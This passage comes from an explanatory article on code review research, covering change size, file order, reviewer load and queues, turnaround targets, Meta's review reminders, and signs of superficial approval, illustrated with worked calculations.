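| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean defects found | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.50 |
| Mean yield | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Mean review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Review rate | 219 lines an hour | 1,233 lines an hour | 520 lines an hour |

Because the defects differed in difficulty, Baum and colleagues also compared detection rates for a single kind, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. Of the 50 participants, 38 (76 percent) found the one in the small change. Change A contained two such defects, and of the 25 people who reviewed it straight after the small change, nine (36 percent) found one and eight (32 percent) found the other. Everyone in that group who found either defect had also found the one in the small change.

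This effect is large, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on defect density, but it doesn't justify a limit of 200 or 400 lines. Reviewers had the same yield on change B, which is close to the lower limit, as on change A, which is well above the upper one. Yield fell somewhere between 31 and 233 lines, mostly within the range considered safe under the Cisco advice. Change B had more complicated logic and change A contained a lot of moved code, which may explain why doubling the lines made no difference. A limit in lines is at best a rough guide to how hard a change is to review.

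The changes also differed in how fast they were read, not only in size. The participants read the small change at about 219 lines an hour and change A more than five times as fast, so they might have found more defects in change A if they had spent two hours on it.

Baum and colleagues investigated whether large changes overload working memory, which holds information while a person is using it. They tested the working memory of 45 of the participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. The scores correlated at 0.24 with the number of "delocalized" defects found, which a reviewer can find only by considering several parts of the code together. For other defects, the correlation was practically zero. Review time correlated more strongly with the number of delocalized defects found, at 0.44, although finding more defects also takes more time.

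Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that large changes lowered the yield more for reviewers with less working memory. Such a pattern would be expected if overload explained the lower yield, so they concluded that reviewers may instead have put in less effort than the large changes needed. Setting aside enough time could cure a lack of effort, but a reviewer who can't hold the whole change in mind needs it in smaller or better organised pieces.

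### Where the session limit comes from

An AgileConnection article derives the one-hour limit from two others, a maximum of 400 lines at once and a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour. But 400 lines take an hour only at the maximum speed, so a reviewer who followed the advice to read more slowly would need longer. The article adds that performance is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort, and counts the one-hour limit's agreement with this belief as support for the study.

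Conley says the full study also describes a stark drop in defects found after about an hour. That is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that defects per hour stayed constant across all reviews, because such a drop should have lowered the hourly averages of longer reviews.

A falling rate of discovery wouldn't prove that reviewers were tired, because the rate also falls as fewer defects are left to find. If a change contains ten defects and a reviewer finds, on average, 40 percent of those remaining in each half-hour, she finds 4 in the first half-hour, 2.4 in the second and 1.4 in the third. Her hourly rate drops from 8 to under 3 even though her skill hasn't changed. To measure fatigue, an experimenter would have to give the same code to some reviewers when they are fresh and to others after an hour of reviewing something else.

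The 2019 experiment comes close to this because each participant read the two large changes in random order. When change A came last, 10 of 25 participants found the first swapped-value defect and 8 of 25 found the second, about the same as when it came earlier. Across both large changes, participants spent 31 percent less time on their second large review and found 19 percent fewer defects. They seem to have stopped sooner rather than become worse at spotting defects while reading.

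But the mean times for the three reviews add up to 59 minutes, so the experiment ended at about the point where the supposed drop begins. Another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews, and they may have been the most tired. Baum and colleagues also asked participants how long they had worked that day and how fresh they felt, and neither answer was closely related to the number of defects found.

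An hour is still a reasonable time to pause and decide whether to continue, since concentration surely fails eventually and a pause does little harm. But a reviewer who is ten minutes from finishing has no evidence-based reason to stop at 60 minutes, and the Lucent inspections allowed up to two hours.

### The last file gets less attention

A reviewer's attention can also run out within a single change. Review tools usually list files alphabetically. In slides on reviewer behaviour, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the top file in more than half of reviews. A file's name can therefore affect how carefully reviewers read it.

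Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested this with 106 participants, who reviewed a change of five files with 44 to 63 lines each. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, then swapped the two files for about half the participants, renaming files to keep the list alphabetical. One defect was a missed corner case in a shop's discount rules. Customers at level 2 should get 10 percent off, but the code starts the discount at level 3. The other was a missing "break" statement that made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost.

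| Defect | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants found the corner-case defect, compared with 18 of 50 when the file came last. The chance of finding it was therefore 25 percentage points lower, and the odds (the number who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64 percent lower. The difference for the missing break was small enough to be due to chance. Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The change was roughly 250 lines long, so a team that keeps to the usual size limits can still have this problem.

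The same researchers looked at 219,476 pull requests on GitHub and found that files later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after they accounted for the size of the edits and for test files, which tend to come last. Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed defects, and file order seems to have only a slight effect on later bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) followed files from 330,343 pull requests to the next change that touched them. That change was a bug fix for 56.7 percent of files listed first and 61.5 percent of files listed thirtieth.

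Position explains almost none of the variation in their data, and even the small rise is hard to interpret. Only a pull request with at least 30 files has a thirtieth file, so the comparison partly reflects the size of the pull request. The researchers also identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the descriptions of later edits, so the error may have been unrelated to the earlier change. Their finding about attention is more direct. Each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7 percent, so ten more files lower them by about 60 percent.

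### Handling a large change

Suppose a developer submits a 1,000-line change to a billing system. It moves 500 lines of existing code to a new file, adds 300 lines that calculate discounts, and updates 200 lines elsewhere to use the new calculation. The team can split the change into smaller ones, reorder it, divide it among reviewers, or spread the review over several sessions.

Splitting is usually the best choice when a change does several separate things. Here the author could submit the move by itself, and the reviewer could compare the old and new files with a tool in a few minutes. That would leave 500 lines to read closely. Baum and colleagues cite user studies in which separating unrelated edits helped reviewers. In one of these, by Tao and Kim, it improved reviewers' understanding of the code. Better understanding should help reviewers find defects, but it is not a measure of yield.

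When a change is split, the author has to make each part work without the next one. If the author submits three parts one after another and each waits four hours for approval, the whole change takes 12 hours instead of four. The reviewer also loses context. If the discount calculation is in one review and the code that calls it is in another, neither review shows both halves of a swapped-value error. The reviewer may also miss the benefit of looking over the whole change first. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments by Uwano and by Sharif, Falcone and Maletic, in which people who spent longer on an initial read-through of all the code found the defect sooner.

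The author should divide a change by purpose, even if one part runs to 300 lines, and link the parts to each other with a short description of the whole. Splitting a coherent change into tiny pieces probably goes too far. Rahman and colleagues found that pull requests of two or three files were followed by more bug fixes than those of about ten. Their measure is too crude to make ten files a target, but their result doesn't support the idea that the smallest change is always the safest.

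A change that can't be split can still be presented in a better order. *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, objects that alphabetical lists leave reviewers to work out how the parts connect. It recommends keeping related parts together and putting information before the code that depends on it. In the billing change, the discount rules would come before the code that uses them.

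Their later experiment compared good and bad orders for reading a change, but the results were inconclusive. Eighteen participants each read two large changes, one in a good order and one in a bad order. When the edits to each file were kept together, participants found an average of 9.1 defects an hour with the good order and 6.3 with the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the edits to a file could be separated, the average was slightly higher with the bad order.

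The author can suggest an order by adding a sentence or two to the description, telling the reviewer where to start. Some file has to come last, and the risk is that the author will put a file there after wrongly judging it safe. If two people will read the whole change, one of them can read the files in reverse order. Assume each has a 61 percent chance of spotting a defect in the first file they read and a 36 percent chance in the last, as with the corner case, and that they work independently.

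| Two reviewers | Chance that someone finds a defect in the top file | Chance that someone finds a defect in the bottom file |
|---|---|---|
| Both start at the top | 85% | 59% |
| One starts at the top, one at the bottom | 75% | 75% |

The average rises only slightly, but the worst-placed file is reviewed much better without extra effort. The benefit would be smaller for defects like the missing break, which people found almost as often in the last file.

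Dividing the files among reviewers saves each of them time and lets an expert on billing read the billing rules. But then nobody has to understand the whole change. If a defect depends on two places in the code and the team divides the files equally at random, the chance that the two places go to different people is one in two with two reviewers and three in four with four. Assigning related files to the same person reduces the risk. One reviewer should also check every point where the parts interact, which in the example means reading the definition of the new calculation alongside the 200 lines that call it.

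A reviewer who has to read everything alone can still take breaks. At 100 lines an hour, the 500 lines that need close reading would take five hours. If the reviewer split them into five sessions and needed ten minutes to get back into the code each time, the four restarts would add 40 minutes, or 13 percent. Overnight breaks would make each restart longer, because the reviewer would forget more, and the author would wait days for an answer. Restarts stay short if the reviewer stops at the end of a group of related files and writes down any suspected problems that still need checking.

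Planning breaks is safer than waiting until attention fades. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants said that a defect's position had not affected whether they found it, although it clearly had for the corner-case defect. The reviewer can start the next session with the last file from the previous one, since that is the file they are most likely to have rushed.

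## Limiting how much one reviewer has to review

Small changes and planned breaks do little to help a reviewer who has 15 other changes waiting. One large study links long queues with slightly more missed bugs, and another links them with slower responses. Neither study establishes a maximum number of reviews per person, so a team has to work out its own limit from how many hours its reviewers have and how fast they should read.

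### Measuring the load

The easiest measure of load is the number of requests a reviewer has open. But this number depends on how fast the reviewer answers as well as on how much work arrives. Over a long period, the average is

*open requests = requests per day × days each request stays open*

Suppose Carla gets four requests a day, each for a 20-line change, and answers each after a day. David gets four requests a week, each for a 400-line change, and takes a week over each.

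| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Open requests, on average | 4 | 4 |
| Changes a week | 20 | 4 |
| Lines a week | 400 | 1,600 |
| Reading time at 200 lines an hour | 2 hours | 8 hours |

They have equal loads by open requests. Carla has five times David's load by changes, and David has four times Carla's by lines.

Real changes vary even more in size. In *Investigating technical and non-technical factors influencing modern code review*, Baysal, Kononenko and colleagues (2015) studied WebKit, the browser engine used in Apple's Safari. The smallest quarter of WebKit's changes averaged 4 lines and the largest quarter 432, so ten reviews could mean reading 40 lines or 4,320.

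Lines reviewed per week reflect the actual work more closely but, like the review rate, they count moved lines as new and leave out the surrounding code. A team could measure time instead, as Meta does by recording how long each reviewer has a change on screen. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) compared this measure with recent review activity and the number of meetings in the coming week. Sending work to the people with the lowest viewing time reduced the load on the chosen reviewers most, but the researchers also measured load by viewing time, which gave that measure an advantage. Viewing time also makes a reviewer who skims every change appear to have time for more.

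### Queues and missed bugs at Mozilla

The most direct evidence that reviewer load affects review quality comes from Mozilla, which develops Firefox. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla merged in 2013. It traced each later bug fix back to the changes that had last touched the lines the fix removed or rewrote, ignoring changes made after someone had reported the bug. By this method, 54 percent of the reviews had approved a change that introduced a bug.

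The true share may be lower than 54 percent. Mozilla's tracker did not separate bugs from feature requests, so the researchers treated every tracked change as a bug fix. A developer who rewrote a few lines to add a feature could make an earlier, correct change look faulty. On the other hand, the method misses bugs that nobody had fixed by mid-2014. Mozilla now labels changes that break something that used to work, and *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) found that label on 25.6 percent of about 66,000 more recent Firefox changes. This definition is narrower, so the drop from 54 percent doesn't show that reviewers improved.

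The differences between reviewers are better evidence about load than the overall share is. Kononenko and colleagues used regression to estimate the separate effect of each factor on the chance that a review missed a bug. The last column below is calculated from their coefficients for all of Mozilla, assuming they used natural logarithms.

| Factor | Coefficient | Example | Change in the chance of a missed bug |
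|---|---|---|---|
| Requests waiting for the reviewer | 0.017 | from 0 to 10 | +4 points |
| Reviews the reviewer has completed | −0.013 | from 10 to 1,000 | −6 points |
| Developers who commented | −0.124 | from 1 to 4 | −11 points |
| Lines changed | 0.102 | from 34 to 340 | +23 points |

A reviewer with ten review requests waiting was about 4 percentage points more likely to miss a bug than one with none. The link was statistically significant for Mozilla as a whole and for each of its three largest modules. It was strongest for Firefox for Android, where the same difference in queue length was linked to an 11-point increase. Change size was linked to a much larger difference, 23 points, but larger changes also contain more bugs, so that figure doesn't measure how much worse the reviewers did.

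The estimate for participation comes from a separate model that left out the reviewer's queue and experience, so it can't show whether a wider discussion would make up for a long queue. In the same model, more comments from the reviewer were associated with slightly more missed bugs, perhaps because troublesome changes attract comments.

Both models explain only about 13 percent of the variation in whether reviews missed bugs, and a long queue may partly result from the reviewer answering slowly, as David's does. The result also lacks independent support. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites only this study for the link between queues and missed bugs. The evidence is enough to take long queues seriously, but not to set a limit of ten requests.

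### Delay, approval and non-response

Baysal and colleagues found that WebKit reviewers with at most one request waiting took a median of 63 minutes to decide on a change, while those with four or more took 158 minutes. The reviewers with longer queues also had a higher median approval rate, 100 percent compared with 84 percent.

Baysal and colleagues took the higher approval rate as a sign of less thorough review, but they did not trace bugs back to the approved changes, so the extra approvals may have been deserved. Reviewers with very few reviews may also have affected the result. When the researchers compared bug priorities, they excluded anyone with four or fewer reviews at a given priority, because an approval rate based on one review can only be 0 or 100 percent. They do not mention doing the same when they compared queues.

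The longer delays don't prove that load slowed anyone down either. WebKit did not formally assign reviewers, so the researchers counted each request in the queue of whoever eventually reviewed it, from the time it was made. By this method, people who habitually answer late will have long queues even if they get little work. On Blink, which Google split off from WebKit in 2013, queue length had no significant effect on review time or approval.

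Busy reviewers appear faster, rather than slower, when workload is measured by completed reviews. WebKit's most active reviewers had a median response time of 57 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for its least active. An author who wants a quick answer may do well to ask someone who reviews a lot, provided that person doesn't already have several requests waiting.

The WebKit analysis can't show whether overloaded reviewers ignore requests, because it left out unreviewed changes and the slowest 5 percent of reviews. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) examined why invited reviewers don't take part. According to Rigby and colleagues' summary of its results from four open-source projects, past participation and experience were the best predictors of a response. The 2018 paper also cites earlier work by McIntosh and colleagues, who found more defects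 after release in components whose reviews had little participation. Non-response may therefore harm quality, but these findings don't show that load causes non-response.

### Why the busiest reviewers are often the best

A few people do most of the reviewing. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) studied five large open-source projects, including Rust, a programming language, and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The top 20 percent of reviewers did 80 percent of the reviews on average, and between 75 and 84 percent in each project. The median reviewer took part in two to four reviews a month, while reviewers at the 95th percentile took part in 25 to 51. A team's average load can therefore be modest even when two of its reviewers are overloaded.

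Authors have a good reason to keep asking the same people for reviews, since they know the code. But this makes the effect of load hard to see. Suppose an expert finds 70 percent of the defects in a quiet week and 60 percent in a busy one, while a newcomer with no other requests finds 45 percent. An analyst who compared the busy expert with the newcomer would conclude that load does no harm, even though it lowers the expert's detection rate by 10 percentage points.

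Kononenko and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for the number of reviews each person had completed. That number is only a rough guide to expertise, because someone who has done 1,000 reviews may never have seen the file under review. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If experts get the most difficult changes, they will miss more bugs, and their long queues will look more harmful than they are. A better study would compare the same reviewer's busy and quiet weeks, using changes of similar size and difficulty.

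### Sending requests to someone else

Several companies have tried to spread the work by changing their recommenders, the tools that suggest reviewers to authors. Microsoft's WhoDo gives candidates points for having recently edited or reviewed the files and folders in the change. As Hajari and colleagues describe it, WhoDo then divides the points by *e*^(0.5 × open reviews), so someone with four open reviews needs 7.4 times as many points as a colleague with none to rank equally.

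According to Rigby and colleagues, WhoDo shortened reviews by 14 to 21 percent, depending on the project. Microsoft did not report how its reviewers' workload changed, so it is unclear whether reviews became faster because the busiest people had less to do. Ericsson evaluated a similar recommender, which did well at predicting who had reviewed past changes. However, a manual check of 47 changes found no reduction in workload or delay, and Ericsson decided not to adopt it.

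Spreading reviews more evenly can also leave a project with fewer people who know its code. Hajari and colleagues simulated WhoDo on their five projects by replacing one actual reviewer of each change with the tool's first choice. On Rust, the share of reviews done by the top 20 percent of reviewers fell from 84 to 59 percent. But across the five projects, the number of files known to at most one active developer rose by 46 percent, because the tool often chose people who soon left. Hajari and colleagues then designed a recommender that checks whether too few developers know a file and, if so, favours people likely to stay. In the simulation, it spread the work about as well as WhoDo and cut the number of files known to at most one active developer by 28 percent.

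These simulations assume that authors accept every suggestion, and a randomised trial at Meta found that they don't. The recommender picked five candidates, mainly by their familiarity with the author's work and their reviewing record. For half of 28,000 authors, it then ranked candidates higher if they had recently spent less time reviewing. In a test on past reviews, this reduced the first-ranked candidate's workload by 73 percent, but the reduction in the trial was only 18 percent. When the first candidate had time but didn't know the code, authors chose someone further down the list. Rigby and colleagues found no significant difference in how long code changes spent in review or how long reviewers looked at them.

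Another Meta trial looked at review requests addressed only to a team, where each member may assume that someone else will answer. For half of 12,500 authors, the tool also named one person, chosen at random from the top three candidates. This cut the time in review by 11.6 percent and did not significantly affect how long reviewers looked at each change. Changes that already had a named reviewer did not get slower, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from delaying them.

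In a comparison at Firefox, Kucera and colleagues found that review requests to a group took about as long as requests to individuals, but the odds that the change later broke something were 30 percent lower. If 28 percent of individually assigned changes broke something, those lower odds would mean about 21 percent for group requests. Both kinds of request led to an average of 1.16 completed reviews, so extra reviewers don't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that people who choose a change themselves are better suited to it than those the author picks. However, the two kinds of request were not assigned at random, and teams that use group requests may differ in other ways.

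The two companies' results are compatible, because a team can send a review request to the group and name one member who must either review the change or find a colleague who will. Some Firefox teams also delete the group request once somebody has taken it, so that others don't spend time on the same change.

### Calculating capacity

Reassignment works only if someone has time to spare. To check this, a team can compare the reading time it needs with the time it has:

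*hours needed = changes a week × lines per change ÷ review rate*

Suppose eight developers submit a total of 40 changes a week, averaging 120 lines each, and each developer can spend four hours a week on review. Together they have 32 hours to review 4,800 lines.

| Review rate | Hours needed | Share of the 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lines an hour | 48 | 150% |
| 150 lines an hour | 32 | 100% |
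| 200 lines an hour | 24 | 75% |
| 400 lines an hour | 12 | 38% |

These hours cover one reading by one person. If every change needs two reviewers, the hours double. The team should also add time for reading corrected versions and the surrounding code, ideally estimated from its own records. It should use the mean number of lines per change because a few large changes can take up much of the time, and the median would not reflect their size.

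At 200 lines an hour, the team has enough time. But if two of the eight members do 80 percent of the reviewing, as in the open-source projects, they need 19.2 hours between them and have only eight hours. They will have to read much faster, work longer or let requests pile up, while the other six have plenty of time left.

The same calculation gives a limit for each reviewer. If a reviewer has four hours a week and plans to spend 75 percent of that time reviewing 200 lines an hour, the limit is 4 × 0.75 × 200 = 600 lines a week, or five average changes. When changes vary in size, a limit in lines is better than a limit in changes. Reviewers of intricate code should have a lower limit.

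### Why waiting grows near full use

Leaving a quarter of the review time unplanned may look wasteful, but without spare time, waits become very long. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes requests in order, the requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. The average wait before a review starts is

*wait = S × u ÷ (1 − u)*

where *S* is the average time per review and *u* is the share of the available review time in use. At 200 lines an hour, a 120-line change takes 36 minutes. If the reviewer spreads four hours evenly over the week, that is 48 minutes a day, so each review takes up 0.75 of a working day's allowance.

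| Share of review time in use | u ÷ (1 − u) | Average wait in working days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 9 | 6.75 |
| 95% | 19 | 14.25 |

Raising a reviewer's use from 50 to 75 percent adds a day and a half to the wait, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds seven and a half days, because a reviewer can work off a backlog only in spare time. Suppose three unexpected changes arrive, adding 108 minutes of work. At 75 percent use, the reviewer has a spare hour each week and catches up in just under two weeks. At 90 percent, the reviewer has only 24 spare minutes a week and takes four and a half weeks to catch up, and at 100 percent the reviewer never does.

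Real waits will differ from the table, because people review urgent changes first and put in extra hours when they fall behind. Variation in review times also lengthens waits, which is another reason to avoid very large changes. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long.

Sharing a queue should also shorten waits. If two reviewers can each take any request, the formula becomes *S × u² ÷ (1 − u²)*, and the average wait at 90 percent use falls from 6.75 days to 3.2. In the Firefox data, however, shared queues hardly sped up reviews. Kucera and colleagues suggest that people may leave shared work to each other, which would cancel the benefit. Firefox developers also pointed out that sometimes only one member of the group is qualified to review a change.

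### When there is more to review than time allows

Suppose the eight developers start submitting 60 changes a week instead of 40. Such a rise is plausible because AI coding assistants are adding to the volume of code, as *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes. At 200 lines an hour, the team now needs 36 hours of review a week and has 32 available. If nothing else changes, the backlog grows by six or seven changes a week.

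The team can start by reading low-risk code faster. If 40 percent of the 7,200 lines are simple, familiar and easy to undo, reading those at 400 lines an hour takes 7.2 hours. The remaining 4,320 lines take 21.6 hours at 200 lines an hour. The total, 28.8 hours, is 90 percent of the available time, so waits would still be long. To get back to 75 percent, each developer would have to set aside 48 more minutes a week for review.

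The team can also limit how many changes each author may have open. If the limit is two, an author with two open changes has to help review someone else's change before submitting another. Eight authors can then have at most 16 changes open. If the team completes eight a day, the average turnaround is at most two working days, according to the formula for open requests. The team has to check that authors don't get around the limit by submitting larger changes.

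When a team is short of experts, extra hours from everyone else help only if some of those people learn the code. In simulations by Hajari and colleagues, choosing reviewers only for how much they would learn reduced expertise in reviews by 41 percent. A learner should therefore review risky changes with the expert at first and review simpler ones alone. This takes more hours in the short term, so a team should start before its experts are overloaded.

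If reviewers still have more than they can review carefully, the team should agree on which changes can go in without review, such as wording edits on an internal page, and record them as unreviewed. Otherwise, reviewers are likely to make that choice themselves by approving changes they have barely read, and the team's records will show those changes as reviewed.

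## Setting turnaround targets and recognising superficial approval

A reviewer under a deadline can approve a change without reading it closely enough to find its defects and still meet every speed target. Such a superficial approval looks the same in the team's records as a prompt, careful one. Meta shortened review waits without a significant drop in the time reviewers spent looking at changes, but it knew this only because it measured viewing time separately. Teams that don't measure viewing time rely on indirect signs, such as very fast approvals or approvals without comments, all of which also occur in sound reviews.

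### Why organisations set targets

While a change waits for review, its author starts other work and later has to recall how the change fitted together. Colleagues who need the new code also wait. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews*, part of its published engineering guide, therefore sets a maximum of one business day for responding to a review request. It recommends responding soon after the request arrives, unless the reviewer is in the middle of focused work.

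Google's one-day limit applies to each response, not to the whole review, which may take several rounds. A reviewer with no time for a full review can tell the author when to expect one, suggest another reviewer or comment on the overall design. Reviewers can therefore meet the limit and still follow Google's instruction to spend long enough to be certain that an approved change meets its standards.

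Google's usual waits are much shorter than the one-day limit. *Critique and Gerrit*, a blog post by Graphite, which sells review software, quotes waiting times that Sadowski and colleagues found in Google's logs from 2014 to 2016. The median wait for first feedback was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones, so such a limit matters mainly for the slowest requests. The median developer reviewed only four changes a week, and 80 percent reviewed fewer than ten, so a team whose reviewers handle 20 a week can't count on the same waits.

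Meta also concentrated on its slowest reviews. Meta (2022) reports that in early 2021 the median change waited only a few hours, while the slowest quarter took about a day or more. Developers' satisfaction depended on how long the slowest quarter of their own changes took, so Meta targeted that time. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, a newsletter summary of Meta's research, adds that dissatisfaction rose steadily with the wait and had no sharp threshold, so a 24-hour limit is a convenient choice.

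### Meeting a target by waiting less or reading less

The reviewer in the queue calculation has 48 minutes a day for review and receives enough 120-line changes to fill 90 percent of that time. The average turnaround, including the review itself, is 7.5 working days. The same formula gives the turnaround if the reviewer gets more time or reads faster.

| | Review time per day | Review rate | Average turnaround |
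|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 48 minutes | 200 lines an hour | 7.5 working days |
| Twice the time | 96 minutes | 200 lines an hour | 0.7 working days |
| Twice the speed | 48 minutes | 400 lines an hour | 0.7 working days |
| Skimming | 48 minutes | 1,600 lines an hour | 0.1 working days |

Doubling the time spent on review and doubling the reading speed have the same effect on turnaround, so a manager who sees only that figure can't tell which the reviewer did. Skimming shortens turnaround the most. Reading one change faster saves its author only minutes, but an overloaded reviewer who skims every change also clears most of the queue.

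Teams have better ways to shorten the wait for review. Respondents to the survey in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) suggested reserving time for reviews and improving tools and response times. Some would also accept merging a change first and reviewing it later, under certain conditions. The author then doesn't have to wait for review, but a defect may reach users before a reviewer has read the code.

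The same survey shows why a deadline for approval is riskier than a deadline for the first response. The median respondent would accept reviews of up to 800 lines. At 200 lines an hour, an 800-line change takes four hours to read, or five working days for someone who spends 48 minutes a day on review. To approve it within one day, that reviewer would have to read 1,000 lines an hour. With a one-day limit on the first response, they could ask the author to split the change, or say when the review would be ready.

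### Meta's reminders and viewing time

Meta's main measure, Time In Review, is the total time a change spends waiting for a reviewer, excluding the time the author spends on corrections. The company worried that optimising it would encourage people to approve changes without reading them, so it also tracked total viewing time, or "Eyeball Time", which should fall if superficial approvals become more common.

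*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) describes how Meta used both measures to test NudgeBot, a program that sends reminders about changes that have had no action for at least 24 hours. The reminders go to the reviewers a model predicts are most likely to respond. For 28 days, about 15,000 developers worked with the reminders and 16,000 without. Meta randomised groups of developers who often reviewed each other's work, so a reminder to one person was less likely to speed up reviews in the comparison group.

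| Measure | Effect of the reminders | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in review | −6.8% | 0.049 |
| Average time to a reviewer's first action | −9.9% | 0.010 |
| Share of changes taking over three days | −11.9% | 0.004 |
| Share of changes reviewed within 24 hours | no significant change | |
| Time spent looking at changes | no significant change | |

The *p* values give the probability of a difference at least that large if the reminders had no effect. The evidence is weakest for the average time in review, where the *p* value is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The trial is still good evidence that a company can shorten long waits without making reviewers skim. The reminders went out only after a day without activity, so they probably cut time when nobody was reading.

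The result for viewing time is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small decline. Eyeball Time also adds together the viewing time of everyone who reviews a change. Suppose one person used to study a 200-line change for 20 minutes, and a reminder now brings in a second person, so that each looks for 10 minutes. The total is the same, but each reviewer reads at 1,200 lines an hour instead of 600. A team that copies the measure should calculate it per reviewer and per line. Even then it will be inexact, because reviewers may leave the window open without reading, and some read the code in their own editor.

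Another Meta feature, which offers reviewers the next change when they finish one, needs the same check more urgently. Review actions per day rose by 17 percent overall, but Meta's account includes no viewing times for this feature. Because an approval counts as an action, the increase could come from better use of reviewers' time or from hastier approvals.

A company can also review the changes most likely to cause trouble more closely. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomised trial on more than 15,000 Meta changes that a risk model had placed in the top 5 percent. In the treatment group, the tool assigned an extra reviewer and asked authors for a reason if they tried to merge without an expert's approval. These changes received more comments and revisions, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent. The share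 whose final version scored below the model's high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, although this score is not a count of defects.

A target that once left enough time for reading can become too tight as the volume of code grows. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year the lines of code per change rose by 106 percent and the number of changes per developer by 51 percent, mostly because of AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about 3.1 times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. Meta has responded by letting some low-risk changes merge after automated checks alone, although in 2022 it said that every change had to be reviewed.

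Most teams can reasonably aim to give three-quarters of review requests a first response within one working day, counting only time spent waiting for reviewers. The team should count replies such as "I'll read this on Thursday" separately from comments on the code, or the figure could improve without any reviewing. It shouldn't set a deadline for approving risky changes. If reviewers spend less time viewing each line after the target takes effect, the team should find more review hours or relax the target.

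### Experiments on time pressure

Time pressure does not always lower yield. In a controlled experiment reported in *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014), 54 participants reviewed requirements and developed test cases, with and without time pressure. In the requirements reviews, pressure raised efficiency by about 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. There was no statistically significant loss of effectiveness, the measure closest to yield. People with plenty of time may use some of it unproductively.

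However, an experiment of this size could miss a drop in yield of several percentage points, and the result may not carry over to code, because requirements are written in ordinary language. It also provides very little evidence about weeks of long hours. A person can concentrate harder for one short session and recover afterwards, but a team in the last month before a release may be short of sleep and have a growing queue. Mäntylä and colleagues recommended only moderate pressure, for limited periods and on well-structured tasks.

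In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020) examined 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure. The papers cover many kinds of software work, so time pressure could still be harmless in a short review.

Tired reviewers may well miss more bugs, but studies of the time of day don't settle this either. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011), for example, found that code committed to Linux and PostgreSQL late at night was more likely to contain bugs. They studied when changes were committed, not when they were reviewed, so evidence about tired reviewers still has to come from reviews.

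### Signs of superficial approval and later defects

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested whether three signs of weak review are associated with more defects after release. They studied two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one release each of VTK, which processes three-dimensional graphics, and ITK, which processes medical and other images. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects developers fixed in the six months after release. They adjusted for other component characteristics, such as size, complexity and earlier defects.

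They first measured review coverage, the share of changes linked to a record in the review tool. Low coverage was a significant predictor of defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in the other two releases. Even with full coverage, 222 of 1,201 components in Qt 5.0.0 (18 percent) had defects after release, compared with 32 of the other 138 (23 percent). In Qt 5.1.0, the rates were 11 percent for fully covered components and 35 percent for the rest.

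The researchers then looked only at components with full review coverage, to separate weak review from missing review. They dropped VTK from this part of the analysis because it had only eight such components.

| Sign | Definition | Qt 5.0.0 | Qt 5.1.0 | ITK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | Only the author approved the change | More defects | No significant link | No significant link |
| Haste | Approval came too soon for anyone to have read the change at 200 lines an hour | No significant link | More defects | No significant link |
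| No discussion | No other team member commented | More defects | More defects | More defects |

Lack of discussion was the most consistent sign. In both Qt releases, the model predicted at least two defects for an otherwise typical component if more than 71 percent of its changes had no discussion. The largest estimate was for self-approval in Qt 5.0.0, where the model predicted five additional defects for components in which at least 84 percent of the changes were approved only by their authors.

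McIntosh and colleagues also give much lower thresholds. In Qt 5.1.0, their model predicted a defect once 10 percent of a component's changes were hasty, or 13 percent had no discussion. But they rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of 0.1 defects became 1. The thresholds therefore mark where the prediction rises above zero, so a team has no reason to treat them as safety limits.

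The links may also have other causes. Some of the Qt components with the least discussion existed to support older programs, and the researchers suspected that the team had shifted its attention to newer features. Neglected code may have more defects for reasons unrelated to review, such as developers no longer knowing it well. The analysis also compares whole components, so it can't show that the undiscussed changes introduced the defects.

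### How each sign misleads

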